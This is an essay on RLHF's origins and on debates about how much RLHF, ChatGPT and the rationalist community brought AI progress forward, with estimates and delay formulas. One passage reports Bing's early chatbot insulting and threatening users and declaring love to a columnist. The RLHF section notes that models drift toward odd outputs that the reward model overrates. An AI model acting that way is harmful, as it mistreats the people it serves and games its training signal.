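A newly pre-trained language model only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF is a three-step process that trains the model to answer.

1. People write good responses to a sample of requests, and the model trains on these demonstrations by predicting each next word, as it did before.
2. The model writes several responses to each of many new requests, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts these rankings.
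3. The language model writes more responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the chance that the person chooses A is 88%. If the person chose B, training moves the two scores closer together. The third step also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from its state after the first step. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd responses that the reward model scores too highly.

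OpenAI applied all three steps to GPT-3 and released the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses. In the main comparison, raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. RLHF had made the model much easier to use, but not much more able. The comparison measured only which responses people liked, and InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests.

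### From a safety project to a product

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He wanted to train AI systems on human judgements of their actions, and later to have other AI systems help people judge actions that were too complicated to judge unaided. After he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing the idea with a program in place of human raters. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that a test with real people would be more convincing.

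In the resulting 2017 paper, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three others at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without anyone having to define a backflip. Riad Akrour and colleagues in France had already used the same basic approach on much simpler tasks, but most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human ratings was impractical.

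Moving from robots to language took longer than he had planned. A prototype he built with Radford in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving then built a team that finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Researchers worried about safety had kept working on this neglected idea until it was useful, and a separate group led by Ryan Lowe later turned it into a product.

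### Christiano and his critic

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research against the charge that it had sped up AI. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought that holding it back would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the change more abrupt when they found out.

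His main critic in the comments, whom he calls Oliver, was almost certainly Habryka. Habryka was "very confused" by this claim, since RLHF seemed to be approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that imitation gives a company much less control over details, such as keeping a chatbot from saying anything controversial, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He added that no lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

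Christiano replied that ChatGPT differed in other ways too. It used a better model, GPT-3.5, was built for conversation, and was much easier for ordinary people to try. The public had not noticed how far language models had come, and would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues.

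Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of training with and without reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the model outputs that raters scored highest, while text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, was trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. One commenter found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in informal conversation tests and ChatGPT clearly better, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003. The two models may have differed in their other training data. Both also relied on human ratings, so comparing them can't show what OpenAI could have done without such ratings.

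John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, later gave Patel an answer between the two positions. He doubted that one round of training GPT-3.5 to imitate purely human-written examples would have been enough. But he thought an outsider who ran several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs, "could have gotten pretty close", though not easily. His colleagues also played down the technical advance. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, said that adding conversational data had made a big difference.

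Together, these accounts suggest that developers could have replaced the reinforcement learning with another method, but would still have needed to use human judgement repeatedly in some form. Other companies were also working on getting models to follow instructions. In 2021, Google researchers showed that training a language model on many tasks written as instructions made it better at following new ones. They trained it to imitate example answers, without using human rankings.

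It is less clear who else would have developed full RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have developed it or something equally good, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had switched to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and asked for examples at organisations that Christiano had not influenced. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists DeepMind's Sparrow as a third chatbot beside ChatGPT and Claude. But Irving was a senior author of the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow isn't an independent example.

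Another commenter responded to Christiano's defence by arguing that developing RLHF did little for safety if companies would have adopted it anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something earlier, or differently, still matters. That is a fair answer, but the same reasoning applies to the harm of speeding up AI as well as to the benefit for safety.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano called the figure "totally unreasonable", because OpenAI's existence, the transformer, GPT-3 and Google's decisions also deserved some of the credit. He then learned that Habryka was counting all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside large companies. Christiano put that total at $200–500 billion and was willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased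 it by 2–5%. Their final estimates of how much sooner ChatGPT would make AGI arrive differed by a matter of weeks. A third commenter pointed out that such shares of credit needn't add up to 100%. For example, if two founders would each have given up without the other, each is responsible for the whole company.

### Bing as a test of imitation

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Some users soon got insults and threats from it, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose got declarations of love during a long conversation. Fortune (2023) reported that Roose admitted he had been trying to push the chatbot beyond its usual responses.

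Branwen guessed that Microsoft had rushed out an early version of GPT-4 that had been trained on sample conversations but not with RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Bing showed what the next best method after RLHF could do. He called the result "economically unviable".

Branwen was right about the model. Microsoft said in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4, according to the web history Neuron Makers. He was probably also right about the training. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing this version without more training, and that Microsoft released it anyway. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, described an update that included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which suggests that RLHF was new to the product. A New Yorker article later described hundreds of workers rating GPT-4's answers for Microsoft,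 but it left unclear whether they did this before the launch.

Even if Bing was trained without RLHF, it is a poor test of training by imitation. It could search the live web, so articles about its outbursts could end up in its own prompts. Parakhin said that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and started continuing the user's side of an argument. One commenter noted that Bing often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with reinforcement learning. This difference suggests that Bing was trained carelessly. Microsoft also kept the product running, at first by limiting conversations to five turns.

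Habryka's argument is stronger when applied to large companies. Another commenter guessed that RLHF only slightly improves a model's good responses but does more to prevent bad ones. A company with a reputation to protect may decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst responses.

### Who else had a chatbot

Google had reached this point before OpenAI, with Meena and then, in May 2021, LaMDA. LaMDA learned from human ratings how to score replies. It wrote several replies to each message, removed those it scored as unsafe and chose the best of the rest. Google had found its own way to use human judgement without reinforcement learning. Schulman told Patel that these chatbots were good at conversation but suited to fun, such as pretending to be a character, rather than practical work, such as improving a user's code.

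Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped build Google's chatbots, wanted to let the public use them. Google refused, saying that the technology did not meet its standards for safety and fairness. It also had a profitable search engine whose users expected correct answers. And it had seen Microsoft withdraw a chatbot called Tay in 2016, within a day of launch, after users taught it to post racist messages. Google was worried about offensive or wrong answers rather than AGI, and that worry would have slowed it down even without the rationalists.

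Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Users could talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. The service became popular, though much less so than ChatGPT.

Meta was less cautious than Google. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot based on its own version of GPT-3, on a free website for Americans. Reporters soon got it to repeat conspiracy theories and criticise Zuckerberg, and it never found a large audience. ChatGPT's success evidently required more than a free chat page. BlenderBot lacked RLHF, but its weaker model may explain its failure equally well. In November Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and took down the public demo after three days because the model wrote convincing nonsense.

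Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but delayed releasing it, partly to test its safety and partly to avoid speeding up competition. The journalist Karen Hao later reported that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI's executives to hurry out their own. If so, Anthropic's caution let OpenAI release a chatbot first, and rivalry between two groups of people who had worried about AI together brought ChatGPT's launch forward. But Anthropic's delay can't be counted as the rationalists slowing AI down, because Claude probably wouldn't have existed without them.

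### What the launch caused and what it revealed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that it had a million users within five days and 100 million monthly users within two months. Its popularity surprised its makers, and Leike told Heaven that they didn't know what was driving it.

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December and moved staff onto AI products. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a small version of LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts as a "new paradigm" in search (Oreskovic, 2023).

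Microsoft had been working toward a Bing chatbot for years. *Sydney (Microsoft)* traces it to experiments in India in late 2020, and Parakhin said that the first version used one of Microsoft's own models. OpenAI gave Microsoft its newer model in the summer of 2022, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. Indian users were calling the chatbot "rude" that November. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

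Much of what appeared in early 2023 therefore existed before ChatGPT:

| Product or deal | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot | In testing, with GPT-4 available | Hurried launch in February 2023 |
| Bard | LaMDA open to a few testers | Public release from March 2023 |
| Claude | Working but private | Released in March 2023 |
| GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | Released in March 2023 |
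| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | Under discussion by October 2022 | Announced in January 2023 |

Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Kahn (2023) described in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* the week it was announced, was only partly a response to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's launch showed how capable these models already were. It also made companies more willing to release them, because a slow, cautious launch now meant losing customers to a rival.

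Christiano expected that GPT-4 would soon have had the same effect. That is reasonable if the only change is that OpenAI never launches ChatGPT, but without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-4 or new Bing either. Google would still have had LaMDA and its reasons for keeping it private. Shazeer and De Freitas could still have left Google in frustration and started Character.AI, which would have been the company most likely to push Google to release a chatbot. But Character.AI's customers came for entertainment, so it might have been some time before Google saw it as a threat to search.

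## How many months or years: the estimates and the arithmetic

Nobody can observe how long Google would have waited without OpenAI, but people on LessWrong have guessed at similar questions. Their estimates of the speed-up range from one week to more than a decade. They disagree to some extent, but much of the spread arises because they were answering different questions.

Some guesses cover the effect of everything the rationalists did. After Habryka wrote in 2023 that the community's effect on AI timelines felt quite large, the commenter who had argued from graphics cards asked what he meant, having had the impression from an earlier conversation that Habryka was thinking of more than a decade, not 6 to 48 months. Another person replied that a decade was "quite extreme" as an average and gave about a 3% chance that the speed-up was that large. Another commenter, who was very angry about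 what had happened, estimated around five years. Someone else was surprised that anyone thought it was only five, having assumed people meant 10 to 40.

Other guesses are about OpenAI alone. Critch (2023), who had previously worked for MIRI, argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that OpenAI had reduced the danger from AI on balance, because its useful but fallible products gave the public something concrete to discuss. Several readers disagreed, and two of them estimated how much time had been lost because of OpenAI's decisions.

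| Who and when | Change to history | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, early 2023 | OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka, early 2023 | OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| A reader of Critch's post, 2023 | OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT or GPT-4 | Chatbots from Google and others | About 6 months |
| Another reader of Critch's post, 2023 | OpenAI doesn't bet on GPT-3 or RLHF | A system like ChatGPT | 3–7 years |
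| Branwen's opponent, 2020 | OpenAI doesn't bet on scale | Very large language models | A handful of years at most |
| A commenter answering Manheim, 2025 | No Yudkowsky, Bostrom or direct replacement | The state of AI in 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Manheim's story, 2025 | Nobody believes in AGI | A model like the first ChatGPT's | About 3 years, mostly made up by 2028 |
| The graphics card commenter, 2023 | No rationalist influence | AGI | Under 4 years |
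| A second commenter, 2023 | No rationalist influence | AGI | About 5 years on average |
| A third commenter, 2023 | No rationalist influence | AGI | 3% chance of over 10 years |

One person could believe both Christiano's estimate of a few weeks and the reader's estimate of 3–7 years, because they are estimates of different things. Christiano imagines that a single product launch hadn't happened, when GPT-4 already existed, and estimates the effect on when AGI arrives. The reader imagines that OpenAI hadn't made two decisions years earlier, and estimates the effect on when chatbots arrive. The six-month estimate is also for a scenario in which OpenAI's earlier work still happened, so Google could learn from GPT-3.

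The last three rows concern nearly the same question, but they give a ceiling, an average and the chance of an extreme case. An average can be far from the most likely value. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the speed-up was two years, a 30% chance that it was eight, and a 10% chance that it was fourteen, the average is five years, although the most likely value is two. The graphics card commenter and the second commenter still disagree, because the average can't be five years if the speed-up was certainly less than four.

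### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Most of these people gave little or no calculation for their estimates. Christiano and Habryka gave some of theirs in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where they tried to convert amounts of money into amounts of time.

To support his claim that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, Habryka started from total spending of $200–500 billion in 2023. He guessed that such spending varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

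Christiano then estimated that 2–5% more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If a year's progress were proportional to that year's spending, 2–5% more money would gain 2–5% of a year, or about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano's lower figure allows for diminishing returns, since doubling the money doesn't double the progress. His overall estimate for the launch was one to four weeks.

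Habryka got a higher figure mainly because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI research than most AI spending does. He guessed that this made each dollar count three to five times as much, though he had "huge uncertainty" about that. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense. With both adjustments, he estimated that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks from the technique alone.

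Both men wrote within about three months of ChatGPT's launch, before anyone knew how long the boom would last. If ChatGPT brought forward several years of rising investment, an estimate based on one year's $10 billion is too low. When Reuters reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

### Limited by compute or by insight

The reader who guessed 3–7 years used two deliberately oversimplified models to explain why OpenAI's decisions might matter so much. In the first, progress is limited by compute, so AGI arrives when compute becomes cheap enough, and good ideas can't speed it up. OpenAI can make GPT-3 appear early by spending more than others would, but it can't change the date of AGI. Its work is then entirely beneficial, because people get an earlier warning and safety researchers have more time to study the models.

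In the second model, progress is **limited by insight**. AGI requires a series of discoveries, which researchers make roughly in order, and the price of compute doesn't matter. The transformer and the scaling of GPT-2 up to GPT-3 are two of these steps. If OpenAI takes a step five years early, everything after it can come five years early too. The impressive result may also attract people who take the later steps faster.

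Suppose that without OpenAI, large language models would appear in year 10 and AGI in year 25, and that OpenAI brings the language models forward to year 5. If compute is the limit on AGI, it still arrives in year 25, and the gap between the two grows from 15 years to 20. If insight is the limit, AGI arrives in year 20 and the gap stays at 15 years.

The reader thought the real world was closer to the insight model, and so judged OpenAI harshly. Another commenter replied that the years before language models were of little use for safety, because researchers had imagined AGI as something like an ordinary program and much of their work turned out not to fit neural networks. The commenter argued that the time that matters is between language models and AGI, when people can make real progress on safety. The reader thought this framing was fair, and guessed that language models come a fairly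 predictable time before AGI because they are useful enough to drive its development. If so, OpenAI could have brought AGI forward by years while hardly changing the time available for useful safety work.

### A formula for the wait

If the obstacle was what companies were willing to spend, a short formula gives the length of the delay. Suppose a training run costs C, and an ordinary lab would spend at most B on it. Each year, the cost of getting the same result falls by a factor of g, and the lab's budget grows by a factor of b. After t years the run costs C/gᵗ, and the lab will spend B × bᵗ. The lab can go ahead when the two are equal, which happens after

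t = ln(C/B) / ln(g × b)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula needs the cost of training a model, which can fall at a different rate from the price of using one.

This table gives the delay in years when the run costs ten times what an ordinary lab would spend.

| Yearly fall in cost | Budgets stay the same (b = 1) | Budgets double every year (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips alone (g = 1.35) | 7.7 | 2.3 |
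| More computation per dollar (g = 1.49) | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Cheaper computation and better algorithms (g = 3) | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The first value of g comes from Rahman's finding that chip performance doubled every 2.3 years. The second is Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar, which suits the formula better because budgets are measured in dollars.

The tenfold ratio is only an illustration. For GPT-3, the ratio may have been smaller, because Google had already used about a third as much compute on its chatbot Meena. If Meena's compute is a guide to what Google would have spent on a language model, C/B was about 3, and the delay is one year with g = 3 and a constant budget. But Google might have spent far less on a model that nobody had asked for. If C/B was 100, every figure in the table doubles.

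B depends on how much a company's managers are willing to spend, which is often much less than the company could afford. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, the 2020 post that prompted Branwen's argument about GPT-3, estimated that technology companies could already fund models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, at up to $1 billion each.

Willingness to pay can also change suddenly. One persuasive employee or one striking result can raise a budget tenfold in a month, which no steady growth rate would predict, and the formula's delay would then be too long. The delay could also be too short, because the formula gives the date when an ordinary lab would be willing to pay for the run. The lab might not think of doing it until later, as Baidu's slowness to act on its power law suggests.

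### How fast training gets cheaper

The result depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI. They collected results for 231 language models on standard collections of text and fitted a scaling law of this form:

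error = a/N^α + c/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. An added term for time lets a model from a later year behave as if it had more parameters and data than it did. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast these "effective" quantities grew. For example, if better methods halve both the parameters and the data needed every 16 months, they halve the compute needed every eight months, because compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data.

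Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the halving time, 8.4 months, corresponds to a 2.7-fold saving in computation each year. If computation per dollar also improves 1.49-fold a year, the combined yearly improvement, g, is 4.0, and a lab with a constant budget would wait 1.7 years to afford a run that now costs ten times its budget. The data were noisy, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which gives delays of 1.1 to 2.3 years. Ho and colleagues measured only improvements in pre-training, not techniques such as better prompting and later fine-tuning.

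More recent work suggests that this rate is too fast to use here. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for the whole period. They replaced the improved components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements made little difference, each saving less than half the compute, and their combined saving was smaller than the individual figures suggested.

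The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach's team compared it with the LSTM, the recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. To reach an easy target for predicting text, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder target, it needed 29 times as much, and the team calculated that it would need about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. The team's models had at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for large models are extrapolations.

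Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Of this, a factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and another 3.7 from training on more data for each parameter, as DeepMind recommended in 2022. A lab in 2020 already had the transformer and couldn't gain from switching to it again, so the estimate of the delay should leave out the factor of 352. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves about 9.5 for everything else, or 1.46-fold a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. Combined with cheaper computation, this makes g about 2.2 and the delay for a tenfold gap about three years.

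A different correction gives a figure in between. Gundlach's team cites Whitfill's argument that the original estimate may be about ten times too high, partly because labs with more compute also tended to have better methods. Dividing the estimate by ten leaves a 2,200-fold gain over eleven years, which is about a doubling every year. Multiplying that yearly factor of 2 by 1.49 gives g = 3, the value in the last row of the table, and a delay of 2.1 years.

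The underlying problem affects other estimates too. In its main calculation, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute, but warns that the gain could be larger for bigger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. In that case, neither of the reader's two simple models works alone. A discovery can go unused until someone pays for a large training run, and a lab that never pays for one may not notice what it has discovered. This seems to have been partly true of the transformer between 2017 and GPT-3.

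### Rates that the labs themselves raised

All these calculations use rates observed in a world that contained DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those labs bought chips, published methods and frightened competitors into spending more, so they raised both g and b. Using the observed rates to estimate how soon others would have caught up assumes that g and b would have been the same without those labs.

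The problem is clearest for budgets. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of 1.49 a year, which leaves nearly threefold annual growth from other sources, mostly higher spending. Budgets that double every year are therefore modest by the standards of the real boom, but OpenAI did much to start that boom. *AI 14 a very good sentence*, a newsletter issue that discusses Critch's post, predicts that without OpenAI, DeepMind would be slower and under little pressure to release anything, Anthropic would not exist, Meta would be far less active, and investment would be much lower. It gives no dates. Most of these changes would lower b in the formula.

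They would also lower g. Gundlach's team suggests that steadily growing compute may explain more of the measured progress in algorithms than a steady supply of new ideas. If nobody had trained very large models, improvements that work best at large scale would have saved little. But g wouldn't have fallen to the rate for hardware alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers who can't get more compute may look for ways to use small training runs better, as academic labs already do to some extent. Part of the measured progress was also DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's 2020 scaling advice, and a world without that advice might not have needed the correction.

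If, without the rationalists, g had been 2 instead of 3 and budgets had grown by 20% a year instead of doubling, the delay for a tenfold gap would be 2.6 years instead of 1.3. These figures are invented, but using observed rates mostly makes the estimated delay too short. The size of this error is hard to judge because the compute used for the largest models was already growing fast before OpenAI existed.

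### From a late start to a late finish

Even a correct estimate of the delay to GPT-3 would not give the delay to AGI. The graphics card commenter supposed, for the sake of argument, that the rationalists had given AGI research a ten-year head start, and still expected a world without them to reach AGI less than four years after ours. The commenter expected a hardware overhang to let latecomers catch up quickly, unless a surprisingly large share of progress had depended on a sequence of conceptual insights, as in the insight model.

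The delay to later milestones depends heavily on how fast effective compute (compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms) grows after the late start. Suppose GPT-3 arrives two years late, and a later milestone needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-3. If effective compute grows sixfold a year in the real world, that milestone comes 3.9 years after GPT-3. Growth in the delayed world might be faster because of a hardware overhang, or slower because fewer people are investing.

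| Yearly growth in the delayed world | Years from GPT-3 to the later milestone | Final delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.4 |

The same two-year delay can therefore shrink to less than one year or grow to more than four. These results are close to two of the guesses that seemed furthest apart, 6–12 months and about five years. The two commenters could have agreed on how long GPT-3 would have taken and disagreed only about what would have happened next.

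The slowest case would be unlikely to last long, because a product as popular as ChatGPT would attract investors in any scenario. But the fastest case requires chips and engineers that nobody had been preparing for large models. Growth near the actual rate seems more likely than either, and at that rate most of the original delay would remain.
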